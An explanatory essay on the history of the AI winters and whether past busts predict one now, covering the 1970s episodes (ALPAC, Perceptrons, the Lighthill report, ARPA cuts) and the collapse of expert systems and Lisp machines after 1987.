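# The AI winter story: how researchers inherit it and what it can predict

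## What is the AI winter story, and what do people conclude from it?

An AI winter is a lasting, field-wide fall in funding for artificial intelligence (AI) and interest in it. The standard history has two. The field's founders promised thinking machines in the 1950s and 1960s, could not deliver them, and lost much of their support in a first winter from about 1974 to 1980. A boom followed in expert systems, which are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. That boom collapsed in 1987, and a second winter began. Funding and interest returned after about 2012, when neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, began to win image recognition contests, and the present boom grew out of that revival.

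The phrase "AI winter" dates from the middle of the expert-system boom. In 1984 the Yale professor Drew McDermott told a meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) that some people were already using it for the field's worst case, by analogy with the "nuclear winter" that scientists thought might follow a nuclear war. The historian Thomas Haigh recounts the episode in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a column in Communications of the ACM. Writers who use the phrase today agree on the outline above but on few of the dates. In an earlier column for the same magazine, *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, Haigh argues that the 1970s winter never happened, and he describes the later one as a two-decade slump. In the conference paper *Implications for AI Research*, which compares the expert-system boom with the present one, Senator (2026) accepts both winters and says the second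 was over by the mid-1990s.

### From the story to a forecast

The forecast that people draw from this history has four steps:

1. AI has boomed before. (Historical claim.)
2. Each of those booms ended in a bust. (Historical claim.)
3. AI is in a boom now. (Claim about the present.)
4. So the present boom will probably end in a bust as well. (The inference.)

A *boom*, here, is a period of fast-rising funding, hiring and public expectation in AI. In 1984, for example, anyone who could claim a few months of AI experience could find a well-paid job. A *bust* is a large and lasting fall in funding and jobs after a boom, as when investors turned away from expert-system startups at the end of the 1980s. Neither term refers to technical progress. A *stall* is a marked slowing of that progress. A translation program that makes as many mistakes this year as it did three years ago has stalled, even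 if its maker has just doubled its staff.

Few people would dispute step 3. Senator counted the papers at the AAAI's annual conference whose titles mention large language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots. He found one in 2022, two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. He also cites a figure of more than $252 billion for corporate investment in AI in 2024. Estimates for the expert-system boom are about $1 billion for 1985, and inflation explains very little of the difference.

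Step 2 is weaker than it looks, since it rests on two cases and Haigh disputes one of them. But the argument depends mostly on the move from step 3 to step 4. Forecasters have terms for this kind of move, and they are easiest to learn from an everyday example. Suppose a couple wants to know whether their builder will finish the new kitchen on time.

- The *reference class* is the set of past cases with which a forecaster compares the present one: here, the last ten kitchens that this builder fitted.
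- The *base rate* is how often the outcome in question occurred within that class. If seven of the ten kitchens ran late, the base rate of lateness is 70%.
- To take the *outside view* is to forecast from that record instead of from the details of the case at hand. The couple puts the chance of a late kitchen at 70% and does not let the builder's very convincing schedule talk them out of it.

Someone who follows the four steps is taking the outside view of AI. The reference class is earlier AI booms, and the base rate, on the standard count, is two busts out of two. The result is a *cyclical prior*, the expectation, based on past busts, that any AI boom will end in one. (In statistics, a prior is what one believes before looking at the evidence in the particular case.) A researcher who puts the chance of a bust at 80% before looking at any product or balance sheet from 2026 is using a cyclical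 prior.

The steps do not prove their conclusion. The inference depends on an unstated premise, that the present boom resembles the earlier ones in whatever made them fail. In the standard story, that was exaggeration. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, declared in 1960 that machines would be technically able to take over every human function in an organisation in much less than 25 years. Sponsors paid for promises of this kind, the story goes, and stopped paying when they saw the results. If that is why the funding ended, anyone who hears similar promises today can support step 4 with a cause as well as two past cases.

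Haigh gives a different explanation of why early AI was so vulnerable. In his Communications of the ACM column on the 1970s, he says the work was concentrated in a handful of well-connected laboratories, needed large and expensive computers, and, above all, lacked any technology with enough commercial promise to attract other sponsors. A forecaster who prefers this explanation has to ask whether those conditions still hold, which she can't learn by counting past busts.

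Not everyone who tells the story reaches step 4. Senator assumes that interest will fade, writing of what may follow "when the current enthusiasm wanes". He says researchers should care because, although commercial hopes drive the booms, the busts cut research funding too. Yet he lists three ways a boom can end. The first is disillusionment, which is how the expert systems boom ended in the second winter. The second is realism, a slow deflation in which people learn what the technology is good for and build it into larger systems. The third is explosion, in which the technology meets or exceeds expectations and changes the world, as the internet did after the hype of the late 1990s. He does not rule this out for language models. He therefore accepts steps 1 to 3 without reservation but treats a bust as only one of several possible outcomes. His most emphatic conclusion is that AI researchers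 should be careful what they claim.

### Four things that "winter" can mean

Ask what happens in an AI winter and the answer tends to be a list. In Senator's, research funding dries up, applicants keep the term "AI" out of their proposals, companies end their investments and shut down pilot projects, and articles appear on why the technology failed. These things are related, but they are not one thing, and a good deal of confusion about past and future winters comes from treating them as one. Four meanings need to stay apart:

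- Less money: grants, government programmes and private investment shrink.
- Fewer jobs: companies close their AI groups, and universities have fewer places for doctoral students and postdocs.
- A discredited label: people stop calling their work "AI", whether or not they stop doing it.
- Slower technical progress: the systems improve less from year to year than they did before.

After 1987, AI's funding, jobs and reputation declined to different degrees. *Between the Booms*, Haigh's column in Communications of the ACM, describes a broad fall in funding, with startups unable to raise money and grants harder to win. Graduate students and postdocs had fewer openings, but Haigh has seen no evidence that established AI professors left for other areas in large numbers or that AI courses disappeared from universities. The AI label fell badly out of favor, and some corporate groups continued under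 other names, while software firms sold much the same rule-based automation as "business logic".

Technical progress continued during the second winter, although expert systems themselves may have been an exception. The computer scientist Judea Pearl published his method for reasoning with probabilities in 1988. By about 1992, statistical methods were displacing hand-written rules in the analysis of language, and by the end of the decade an ordinary home computer could produce a usable transcript of continuous speech.

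Records showing that the label "artificial intelligence" disappeared can be misread as evidence about money, jobs and progress. Suppose a university has an Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1986, with twelve staff and a grant of $2 million a year. By 1992 the laboratory is gone from the university's directory, and a search of that year's grants finds none with "artificial intelligence" in the title. A historian who works from those two records will report that the money ran out and the staff left. But the director has only renamed the laboratory the Decision Support Group. It employs eleven of the same twelve people, receives $1.9 million from another office of the agency that funded the laboratory, and has just finished a scheduling program twice as fast as anything the laboratory had in 1986.

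People can make the same mistake with real data. Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM that by 2010 references to artificial intelligence in a large collection of English texts had fallen to less than a third of their peak frequency and were still dropping. That is a fair measure of how unfashionable the term was, but it would have been useless as a gauge of the technology. The neural-network researchers whose work set off the present boom were then using names such as "machine learning" for what they did, and their breakthrough in image recognition came two years later.

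Some of the disagreement about dates probably has the same source. Haigh's two-decade slump fits his evidence on how much people talked about AI and how many attended its conferences. Attendance peaked in 1986, was lowest around 1999 and fully recovered only in the early 2010s. A writer who looks for new methods from laboratories has reason to end the winter in the mid-1990s, as Senator does.

The most important distinction for the forecast is between a bust, when money and jobs shrink, and a stall, when AI systems stop improving. Step 4 predicts only a bust, though people who hear "another AI winter is coming" could easily take it to mean a stall as well. A student deciding whether to start a doctorate in AI should care about the bust. Someone trying to work out what AI systems will be able to do in 2032 needs a forecast of progress, which a bust affects only indirectly, by leaving some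 research unfunded.

### Why the memory is inherited

An *inherited memory* is a set of beliefs about a past episode held by people who learned of it from others and did not live through it. For example, a machine-learning engineer born in 1995 can have only an inherited memory of the collapse of expert systems. Most people now working in AI are in the same position because the field was small when the revival began and is now very large.

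The field's best-known conference, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, dates from 1987 and has grown rapidly since 2012. NeurIPS (2025) counted 1,676 attendees in 2012, 3,852 in 2015, 8,008 in 2017 and 13,000 in 2019. After two virtual years, the conference had 15,390 attendees in 2022 and about 26,382 registrations in 2025, roughly nine in ten of them in person. The 2025 total is nearly sixteen times the 2012 figure, so even if everyone who attended in 2012 had come back, they would have made up about 6% of it.

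These are attendance figures for one event, and they do not show when anyone entered the field. They also exaggerate its growth. Neural networks went from a minority interest to the main method of AI in those years, so some of the newcomers to NeurIPS must have been experienced researchers from other conferences. Publications grew more slowly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts AI publications in computer science at about 102,000 in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024, a factor of two and a half. If output per researcher stayed level over that period (a big assumption, which cannot be checked from these figures), about 60% of those publishing in 2024 had arrived since 2013, even if nobody left the field in between.

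Some researchers who lived through the winter have since retired. Someone who began a doctorate at 23 in 1987, when the expert-system market collapsed, turned 62 in 2026. People who joined the field in the 1990s or 2000s spent years of their careers in the winter on Haigh's dating, but many of them missed it on Senator's. Anyone who joined after 2012 has seen only growth on either dating.

This evidence shows that most researchers did not live through an AI winter, but not whether they know the story or believe it. Senator sees "minimal awareness" of earlier booms and busts among colleagues who discuss the limits of language models at length, though this is his impression and he cites no survey. If he is right, fewer researchers know the story than its reputation suggests, and a boom might be more fragile when many of the people in it have never heard of a bust.

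For researchers who do hold the memory, the four steps can be read in two ways. A researcher who expects a bust may be trusting a track record over a persuasive plan, as the couple did with their builder. If so, she doesn't need to have been there, just as nobody needs to have lived in the ten kitchens to count how many were late. Or she may be treating two episodes as a law because they share a memorable name, even though one of them is disputed, they differed from each other, and they may differ more from the present. Which reading is right depends on how much anyone can conclude from two cases, how closely those cases resemble the boom of the 2020s, and how people who made the same forecast before her have fared.

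## Was there an AI winter in the 1970s?

There probably wasn't an AI winter in the 1970s, if a winter has to cover the whole field. Governments cut funding for AI research in the 1960s and 1970s, deeply in a few places. But writers who describe a general winter combine five episodes: a 1966 report on machine translation, a 1969 book on neural networks, a 1973 report on AI in Britain, a change in how the US military funded science, and the end of a speech recognition programme. Different people made these decisions for different reasons, and the first two episodes came well before 1974, the winter's usual starting date.

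### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

In the 1950s, the US government began funding research on machine translation from Russian, and by 1964 its agencies were worried about how little it had produced. A joint group on machine translation, run by the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Central Intelligence Agency, set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired the committee. Two of the other members had worked on machine translation and lost faith in it.

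The committee's choice of question did much to determine its conclusion, as Hutchins (1996) shows in *ALPAC*. Its members agreed that an agency could justify such research either as an intellectual challenge relevant to the agency's mission or as a way to cut costs or meet a practical need fairly soon. They decided that only the practical argument applied to machine translation. So they asked whether the government needed machines to translate Russian, and found that it hardly needed more translation at all. The Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. American scientists could learn to read Russian papers in 200 hours or less.

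Machine translation also performed poorly in practice. The US Foreign Technology Division waited at least 65 days for documents it sent to outside translators, but 109 days when it used its own machine system, mostly because people had to correct the output and prepare it for publication. The committee concluded that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and twice as expensive, with no useful version in prospect (Hutchins, 2014).

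Hutchins thinks the committee was right about translation quality but unfair in one of its comparisons. It printed samples from four then-current systems alongside sentences from a famous 1954 demonstration, and remarked that the older sentences read better. They did, but the 1954 program's builders had designed it to handle only a small set of chosen sentences, while the newer systems had to cope with whatever scientific text came in. Hutchins also doubts the committee's much-repeated figure of $20 million for government spending on machine translation. That total includes conferences, research in Britain, linguistics with little connection to translation and, probably, a lot of computer equipment. He puts spending on American machine-translation research nearer $12–13 million.

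The report appeared in November 1966, and Hutchins credits it with ending substantial US funding for about twenty years. In 1976, Troike wrote in *The Future of MT* that the result was the "virtual elimination" of government support, though he considered the cut timely because the existing programs had largely exhausted what was then possible. Some of the projects the report is said to have ended had already stopped or lost their funding, and others continued for years. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964. Georgetown, whose system the committee singled out for criticism, had received no money since 1963. Wayne State University continued until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975.

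This was a real and long bust, but in a single application of computing. The committee did not mean it as a judgement on related fields. Pierce wrote to the president of the National Academy of Sciences, urging that the NSF fund computational linguistics, the wider study of language by computer, on a reasonably large scale.

### *Perceptrons* and the neural networks

The perceptron was the most important early neural network. Frank Rosenblatt developed it in a university laboratory with money from the US Navy. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. It learns by adjusting the weights when it makes mistakes. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proved that machines of this type cannot learn some simple-looking tasks, however long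 they train.

In the smallest example, a perceptron has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and should output "yes" when exactly one of them is 1. Its weights are *a* and *b*, and its threshold is *t*.

- When both inputs are 0 the total is 0, and the answer should be "no", so *t* must be at least 0.
- When only one input is 1 the answer should be "yes", so *a* > *t* and *b* > *t*.
- When both inputs are 1 the total is *a* + *b*. That is more than 2*t*, and therefore more than *t*, so the perceptron answers "yes" when it should answer "no".

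No choice of weights avoids this. A network with an extra layer of units between input and output can do the task easily. Researchers in the 1960s knew this, but they didn't have a way to train such a network.

Neural-network projects had trouble finding money through the 1970s and into the early 1980s. It is much harder to say who cut what than it is for machine translation, because ALPAC's report went to the agencies that funded the research, whereas Minsky and Papert were two academics whose book had its influence through the opinions of other researchers. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who studied the controversy in the 1990s, argued that those researchers came to treat the book as proof that the whole approach was hopeless. Minsky and Papert had proved something narrower. Olazaran also argued that the stronger claim helped to legitimise the rival approach, symbolic AI, in which programs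 manipulate symbols according to explicit rules.

Because of that rivalry, this episode can't count as a winter for AI in general. Neural networks lost ground to another approach within the field, and the people who gained were AI researchers, Minsky prominent among them. Haigh notes in *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides, that by the early 1980s the leading AI textbooks no longer mentioned neural networks at all. There was plenty of other AI work for those textbooks to cover.

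### The Lighthill report

The word "winter" fits Britain best. The country's most important AI centre was at Edinburgh University, where Donald Michie had directed the Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception since 1966. The Science Research Council (SRC), which funded much of British university science, had helped to establish the department with a large grant. Bushell (2025), in *Brain boxes*, describes a department in some trouble by the early 1970s. The psychologist Richard Gregory, who had handled much of the administration, left in 1970. His colleagues disagreed over who should take on his duties and competed for access to the computers, and the university considered moving one research group out of the department. Meanwhile, the SRC worried that British AI was not producing the promised results, and both Edinburgh and Sussex were asking it for expensive American machines.

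The SRC's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked Sir James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician who had never worked in AI, to assess the field. The official reason, according to *Lighthill Report* (1973), was that applications for AI research were increasing and the council wanted an independent view from outside the field. Lighthill acknowledged that he could offer only a layman's personal impression after two months of reading, conversation and letters. He submitted his report in 1972, and the SRC published it the following year with replies from four researchers.

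He divided AI into three categories:

- A, for advanced automation: machines that replace people in particular tasks, such as reading printed characters or working out the structure of a chemical compound.
- C, for computer-based studies of the central nervous system: programs that model how brains and minds work.
- B, for both "bridge" and "building robots": work meant to connect the other two, such as programs that play chess, stack toy blocks or solve common-sense puzzles.

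Lighthill found the results in A and C disappointing but respectable. He was most critical of B, where he thought progress had been so poor that he doubted whether AI was a single field. If B had no good justification, A could again be treated as part of engineering, and C as part of biology and psychology.

Lighthill's technical argument was about what he called the combinatorial explosion. A robot that can choose among ten actions at each step has 100 possible two-step plans and 10 billion ten-step plans, so a program that works on a tabletop can become useless in a kitchen. He argued that programs avoided this problem only when people gave them a lot of detailed knowledge about one particular task. This was very discouraging for anyone hoping for general methods. He highly praised one B project, Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, which followed English instructions about toy blocks, but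 he cautioned against generalizing from one success.

Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that the SRC gave Lighthill a "preliminary steer" before he wrote. Haigh goes further and says the SRC commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. Agar puts more weight on Lighthill's own convictions. Throughout his career Lighthill had held that the best research is closely tied to practical problems, and most of category B had no such tie. On this reading, he would probably have been hard on B even without a hint from the SRC. In a report for the SRC in the mid-1960s, Michie had drawn the subject as a dumbbell, with computer science at one end, brain research at the other and a bridge marked with a question mark between them. Agar concludes that Lighthill must have taken his scheme for dividing up AI, directly or indirectly, from Michie, and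 then used it to attack Michie's work.

A 1982 letter from Lighthill, which Agar quotes, supports the view that Edinburgh was the main concern. Lighthill claimed that the reorganisation after his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish" while Michie "moved to the sidelines". He was defending his own record, but the letter suggests he didn't think he had put an end to British AI.

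The four published replies were mixed. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, basically agreed with Lighthill. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, defended category B and proposed that the letter should stand for "basic" research. Michie complained that Lighthill had not asked the leading American researchers for their opinions, and compared robots to wind tunnels, which engineers build to test theories of flight. Bushell places Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a former chemist in Michie's department, firmly on Lighthill's side, and Longuet-Higgins did agree that AI's main scientific value lay in explaining human thought. But he also wrote that he sympathised with Sutherland's defence of category B, so even the colleague who is supposed to have deserted Michie did not want basic AI research to stop.

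Much AI research in Britain did stop, or at least lost its funding. Bushell says that money for basic AI research there dried up quickly. An introduction to the online edition of Lighthill and colleagues describes a loss of confidence among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade, until a review in 1982 led to a large new government programme. But groups at Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex continued, so some accounts are wrong to say that the report led to the complete dismantling of AI research in Britain. The 1982 reviewers wanted to expand Edinburgh's existing staff and facilities.

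Britain was also a small part of the field. In his reply to Lighthill, Michie put the American effort at at least twenty times the British one. He was arguing for more money, so he had reason to make the gap look large. But if he was roughly right, closing every AI laboratory in Britain would have removed less than 5% of the two countries' combined effort. The Lighthill report could have caused a general winter only by persuading sponsors abroad, and Haigh finds it unclear how, or whether, an attack on one controversial laboratory did that.

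### ARPA and the American laboratories

The most important sponsor was the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the US Department of Defense. In the 1960s it reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, and most of the money went to MIT and Stanford. The agency held no formal competitions for funding and asked for no particular results. J. C. R. Licklider, the first head of its computing office, had been on the faculty at MIT, sent MIT a great deal of money, went back to work there and later returned to ARPA. Haigh remarks that this "might all seem a little too cozy by modern standards", although the same informal system produced early computer graphics and the beginnings of the internet.

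Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, named after Senator Mike Mansfield, which required military-funded research to have a direct military purpose. Most accounts date the change to 1969, while Haigh dates the law that restricted ARPA to 1973. If the earlier date is right, the pressure on American AI began before Flowers approached Lighthill. The amendment's sponsors worried, during the Vietnam War, that the military had too much power over university research. They were not judging AI, and the restriction also applied to ARPA's other fields. Responsibility for basic research increasingly moved to the NSF, a civilian agency. ARPA, which became DARPA when it added "Defense" to its name, began to ask AI researchers for a military justification and to attach more conditions to its grants.

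Disappointment played a part too. The roboticist Hans Moravec, who was a graduate student at Stanford in the 1970s, later told the writer Daniel Crevier that researchers had promised DARPA too much, delivered much less, and then felt obliged to promise even more in their next proposal. He said some people at DARPA decided to teach them a lesson by having "their two-million-dollar-a-year contracts cut to almost nothing". His account is the most vivid evidence for the standard story, in which exaggeration led to the cuts, but he was recalling, years later, what other people had said inside an agency where he did not work. It is good evidence that researchers at the top laboratories felt punished, but weaker evidence of how much money DARPA withdrew.

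The speech-understanding programme shows how messy the details can be. DARPA began it in 1971 as a five-year effort to build systems that could recognise spoken sentences from a limited vocabulary in nearly real time. In the familiar version of what followed, DARPA had hoped for a system that a pilot could talk to, but Carnegie Mellon University produced one that understood English only when the speaker put the words in a particular order. The agency felt duped, the story goes, and in 1974 it cancelled a contract worth $3 million a year.

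The dates do not fit together very well. Carnegie Mellon and two other teams demonstrated finished systems in 1976, when the programme's five years were up. One of Carnegie Mellon's systems, HARPY, came closest to the original goals, though largely because its designers built in information about what a speaker might say. More likely, the programme ran its course and DARPA decided not to pay for another. That would still have been a painful loss for Carnegie Mellon. But declining to renew a five-year project does not necessarily mean giving up on the field, and successful commercial speech recognisers later used technology that the Carnegie Mellon team had developed.

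### Haigh's case for a growing field

All five episodes concern particular groups, and most of the American episodes concern very famous ones. In the December 2023 Communications of the ACM, Haigh argues that historians who look only at such places will miss what was happening everywhere else. He looked for measures that covered more of the field and found two.

His better measure is membership of SIGART, the AI special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, the year of the Lighthill report, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, after what should have been the worst years of the winter, it had 3,500. Membership grew about 19% a year before the supposed winter and about 23% a year during it.

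The growth of computing in general does not explain this, since the ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. By 1978, one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART. Haigh's figures imply that the share in 1969 was at most about one in forty.

The other measure is how often the phrase "artificial intelligence" appears in a large collection of English-language books. Its use stopped growing for a few years in the mid-1960s, recovered by 1970 and then rose steadily until 1980. This is almost the reverse of the standard story, in which the mid-1960s are a golden age and the late 1970s a low point.

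Other evidence also suggests that the field was not falling apart. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977. Haigh counts seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977, as the subject was becoming an ordinary part of computer science degrees. In 1979, American researchers founded their own independent society, the AAAI.

Haigh calls his two data sources a first step, and they have gaps. He gives SIGART's size at only three points, so his figures could miss a brief dip in 1974 or 1975, though the group would then have had to grow even faster afterwards. Members also did not have to work in AI, so a programmer at an insurance company could join to read the newsletter. The group's own bulletin later described the field as a few prominent sites, many smaller ones and a "diffuse set of researchers and developers in other fields" who thought AI might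 be relevant to them.

These measures still provide some evidence, though. The count of phrases in books shows the later winter, so it should also show some sign of one in the 1970s if interest had collapsed then.

### Did the money shrink?

The strongest objection to Haigh's case is that growing interest in AI doesn't rule out a fall in funding. Funding was so concentrated that the number of people in the field could have grown while total funding fell.

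Suppose, for example, that three large laboratories receive $2 million a year each and 40 small groups receive $50,000 each, for a total of $8 million. The main sponsor then halves its grants to the large laboratories, while the number of small groups triples. The large laboratories now share $3 million and the small groups $6 million, so the field's total rises to $9 million despite the cut. If each small group receives only $20,000, however, the same changes reduce the total from $6.8 million to $5.4 million, a fall of about a fifth, even though the field has nearly three times as many groups as before. A count of members would show the same growth in both cases.

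Determining which of these was closer to the truth would require yearly totals for AI funding across all agencies and universities, which the evidence usually cited in this debate does not include. Haigh gives no funding series. *Funding a Revolution*, the US National Research Council's 1999 history of government support for computing, documents the switch to mission-oriented research, and writers who cite it say that AI projects had difficulty finding money by 1974. That is evidence of the mood among applicants, but it does not establish the total. Moravec's figure of $2 million is for a single contract.

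So total spending on AI may have fallen for some years in the mid-1970s. ARPA's share was so large that even a moderate cut there would have taken a lot of new money to replace. But the NSF was funding more basic research, and universities were adding AI courses, which normally means paying people to teach them. Even if the total fell, that would not amount to a winter, because Haigh has good evidence that interest was growing. Nor would it clearly be a bust, since the record contains no evidence that AI jobs were disappearing across the field.

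The evidence best fits a series of local cuts within a growing field. Machine translation lost its American sponsors in the 1960s, neural networks lost favour to symbolic AI, basic research in Britain lost most of its support after 1973, and a few elite American laboratories lost ARPA's generous funding terms. People at those laboratories had good reason to remember the decade as a bad one, and, as Haigh points out, they were also the people most likely to write the memoirs and give the keynote speeches. Someone who joined the field at a less famous university in 1975 would have seen more colleagues, more textbooks and bigger conferences almost every year until the late 1980s. The 1970s are therefore at best a doubtful case for a forecaster who counts past busts, and such a forecast has to rely mostly on the collapse after 1987.

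## What collapsed after 1987?

Three things collapsed between 1987 and 1993, each for different reasons: the market for computers designed to run AI programs, most of the industry that sold expert systems, and the US military's largest AI programme.

### How the boom began

Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University started building expert systems in the late 1960s. His first, Dendral, worked out the structures of chemical compounds, and a later one, Mycin, diagnosed blood infections. Haigh describes the method in Communications of the ACM. Specialists known as knowledge engineers went through the same steps again and again:

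1. They interviewed an expert and turned the answers into if-then rules.
2. They loaded the rules into an inference engine, a program that finds the rules that apply to a case and follows them from one to the next until it reaches a conclusion.
3. They ran test cases and, when a conclusion was wrong, traced the chain of rules behind it.
4. They asked the expert what to change.

Suppose, for example, that a computer manufacturer wants a program to complete its customers' orders, and the program has three rules:

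- If an order includes a disk drive but no disk controller, add a controller.
- If the parts need more than ten slots, add a second cabinet.
- If there are two cabinets, add a cable to connect them.

A customer orders a disk drive and enough other parts to fill a cabinet's ten slots. The program adds a controller, which needs an eleventh slot, so it adds a second cabinet and then a cable. Nobody had to write instructions for this order, and anyone who doubts the result can read the rules that produced it.

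The rules and the engine were separate, so the same engine could be used for many subjects. Feigenbaum's group took the medical rules out of Mycin and called what was left Emycin, an expert-system "shell" that other people could fill with their own rules. Feigenbaum claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules were enough to match a good professional.

The system that convinced businesses was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University designed for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). It did a much larger version of the job in the example, turning customers' requirements for DEC's VAX computers into complete manufacturing specifications. Its first release had 480 rules. Textbooks and magazines reported that it cut months from delivery times by removing a long review, and DEC said that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. (Another common version of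 the claim is $40 million over six years, which is a good deal less impressive.)

Researchers hurried to start companies. Peter Hart, who co-founded one in 1983, recalled that new ones were forming at "what seemed like one a week". Feigenbaum co-founded three. He and nineteen other computer scientists, most of them connected with Stanford, set up Teknowledge with a few thousand dollars each and very little business experience (Roland and Shiman, *Strategic Computing*, 2002). Another of his companies, IntelliCorp, began by selling biologists access to a program that planned gene-cloning experiments. When sales were disappointing, the company switched to expert-system shells.

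Governments added a great deal of money, largely because of Japan. In 1981 the Japanese trade ministry set aside $850 million for the Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build computers that could hold conversations, translate, interpret pictures and reason. Feigenbaum, who was selling expert systems at the time, warned Americans that Japan would overtake them in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles, unless their government paid for "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future". The warning worked, and DARPA launched its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983. Britain set up the £350 million Alvey programme, and European governments set up the ESPRIT programme. The Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 without meeting its main goals, so the threat behind this spending turned out to be much smaller than claimed.

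### Lisp machines

Most American AI researchers wrote their programs in Lisp, a language designed for manipulating symbols and lists. Two MIT spinoffs, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., sold expensive workstations with processors built to run Lisp efficiently. Texas Instruments and Xerox sold similar machines.

Sun and Apollo, meanwhile, were selling general-purpose workstations to far more customers. As Senator explains, the makers of specialised machines could not keep up with competitors with such a large market. Other firms wrote good versions of Lisp for the new workstations, and by 1987 some ordinary desktop computers were as powerful as a Lisp machine. The Lisp machine market, worth about half a billion dollars, collapsed that year. By the early 1990s both MIT companies had failed.

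The second winter is usually dated from this collapse, but the collapse is weak evidence that customers had lost faith in AI. A company that replaced its Symbolics machine with a Sun could still run an expert system, and for less money. If expert systems had been a good buy, cheaper hardware should have helped sell them.

### Why companies gave up on expert systems

Senator says that most of the cost of an expert system came from acquiring the knowledge and writing it down, not from hardware, and a company that bought an empty shell still had to do all of that work. Customers wanted systems that already contained the knowledge for their line of business.

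The knowledge also went out of date. Suppose the manufacturer in the example introduces a disk drive with a built-in controller. The first rule now adds an unnecessary part, which may lead to an unnecessary cabinet and cable. Someone has to notice the mistake, find the rule and correct it without breaking the others. That takes a few minutes with three rules, but with thousands it can be full-time work for a whole department.

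By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems. Haigh argues in Communications of the ACM that companies had bought programs to replace scarce experts, then had to hire new experts to maintain the programs, at wages the boom had pushed up. Few could afford to do what DEC did, and it is not certain that DEC itself gained much. If each of the 59 cost $100,000 a year (a guess, and probably a high one), the bill was about $6 million a year. That would be a small share of the savings if the systems saved DEC $40 million a year, but almost all of them if the systems saved $40 million over six years.

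Expert systems had technical weaknesses too. They were unreliable on cases at the edge of their rules, lacked common sense and could not learn from their mistakes. Some worked well but still saved little. Diagnosis, for example, is only a small part of a doctor's work, so even a perfect diagnostic program would leave most of the working day unchanged.

The industry shrank more slowly than the word "collapse" suggests. Teknowledge merged with another firm in 1989 and lost its stock market listing in 1993 because so few people were trading its shares. But it survived by going back to consulting and custom software, as IntelliCorp did. The other two companies on Senator's list of the most prominent expert-system companies, Inference Corporation and Carnegie Group, lasted until larger firms bought them at the end of the 1990s. Most of the smaller startups did not last as long.

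Relational databases, which store information in linked tables, are a useful comparison because companies began selling them at about the same time. In Communications of the ACM, Haigh points out that the two technologies developed similarly at first. Both started as bold ideas that many people thought impractical. Researchers in university and industrial laboratories then built impressive prototypes, and startups with close university connections turned the prototypes into software platforms. The inventors of both technologies won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. But relational databases became the standard way to store corporate data, and one of the startups, Oracle, is now among the world's most successful businesses.

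Haigh's explanation is that most companies struggled to build the in-house skills that expert systems required. A database also arrived empty, but a company could fill it with customer names and invoices it already had. To fill an expert-system shell, it had to extract knowledge that existed only in its employees' heads. Comparing only two technologies cannot establish what separates a lasting industry from a bust, but it does show that a new kind of software could come out of the same universities, attract the same sort of founders in the same decade, and not collapse. Oracle and its competitors later added rule-based processing to their databases, which gave many companies a little of the expert-system technology.

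### The Strategic Computing Initiative

DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on computing research between 1983 and 1993 through its Strategic Computing Initiative, but only part of this went to AI. The plan was a pyramid, with chip manufacturing at the bottom, new computer designs above it, then AI software and finally military applications. The main applications were an automated assistant for pilots, a battle-management system and a self-driving land vehicle. DARPA's annual support for AI was due to rise from $14 million to $44 million.

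Roland and Shiman give the most detailed account of what followed. DARPA commissioned their history, then withdrew its support, and never gave them full access to its files, so some of the internal arguments may be missing. But they are clear about how much the agency expected from expert systems. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and could apply 50 to 100 of them a second. DARPA wanted systems with 30,000 rules that could apply 12,000 a second, and a generic version that would serve all the military applications. It gave this job to Teknowledge and IntelliCorp. One had no finished product when it applied, and the other had just switched from genetics.

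Neither company succeeded. Their researchers made progress on individual features but could not combine them in one working system. Teknowledge's tool, ABE, arrived late and had no commercial buyers. It was also written in Lisp, but General Motors, one of the company's main investors, wanted programs in C, a more common language.

In the autumn of 1987, the mathematician and computer scientist Jack Schwartz took charge of DARPA's computing office. He thought that any expert systems that worked did so through clever programming for particular tasks, and that AI had no general principles for building a generic one. On an early trip to the West Coast, he sat at one end of a hotel dining hall while AI project leaders stood at the other and had fifteen minutes or less to justify their funding. Richard Fikes, who ran IntelliCorp's project, called it "Kafkaesque". Schwartz let existing contracts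 continue but made clear that Teknowledge and IntelliCorp could expect no more funding for their expert-system tools. He moved money from AI and its applications to software for parallel computers, which split a calculation among many processors.

The initiative's whole budget fell by about a quarter, from $132 million in the 1988 fiscal year to less than $100 million by 1990. Schwartz was also moving money away from AI, so AI funding probably fell by a larger proportion. DARPA stopped publishing annual reports on the initiative after 1988, and the initiative disappeared from the agency's budget in 1993. By then its most successful part, the work on parallel computers, belonged to a new high-performance computing programme that focused on large numerical calculations and no longer aimed at machine intelligence.

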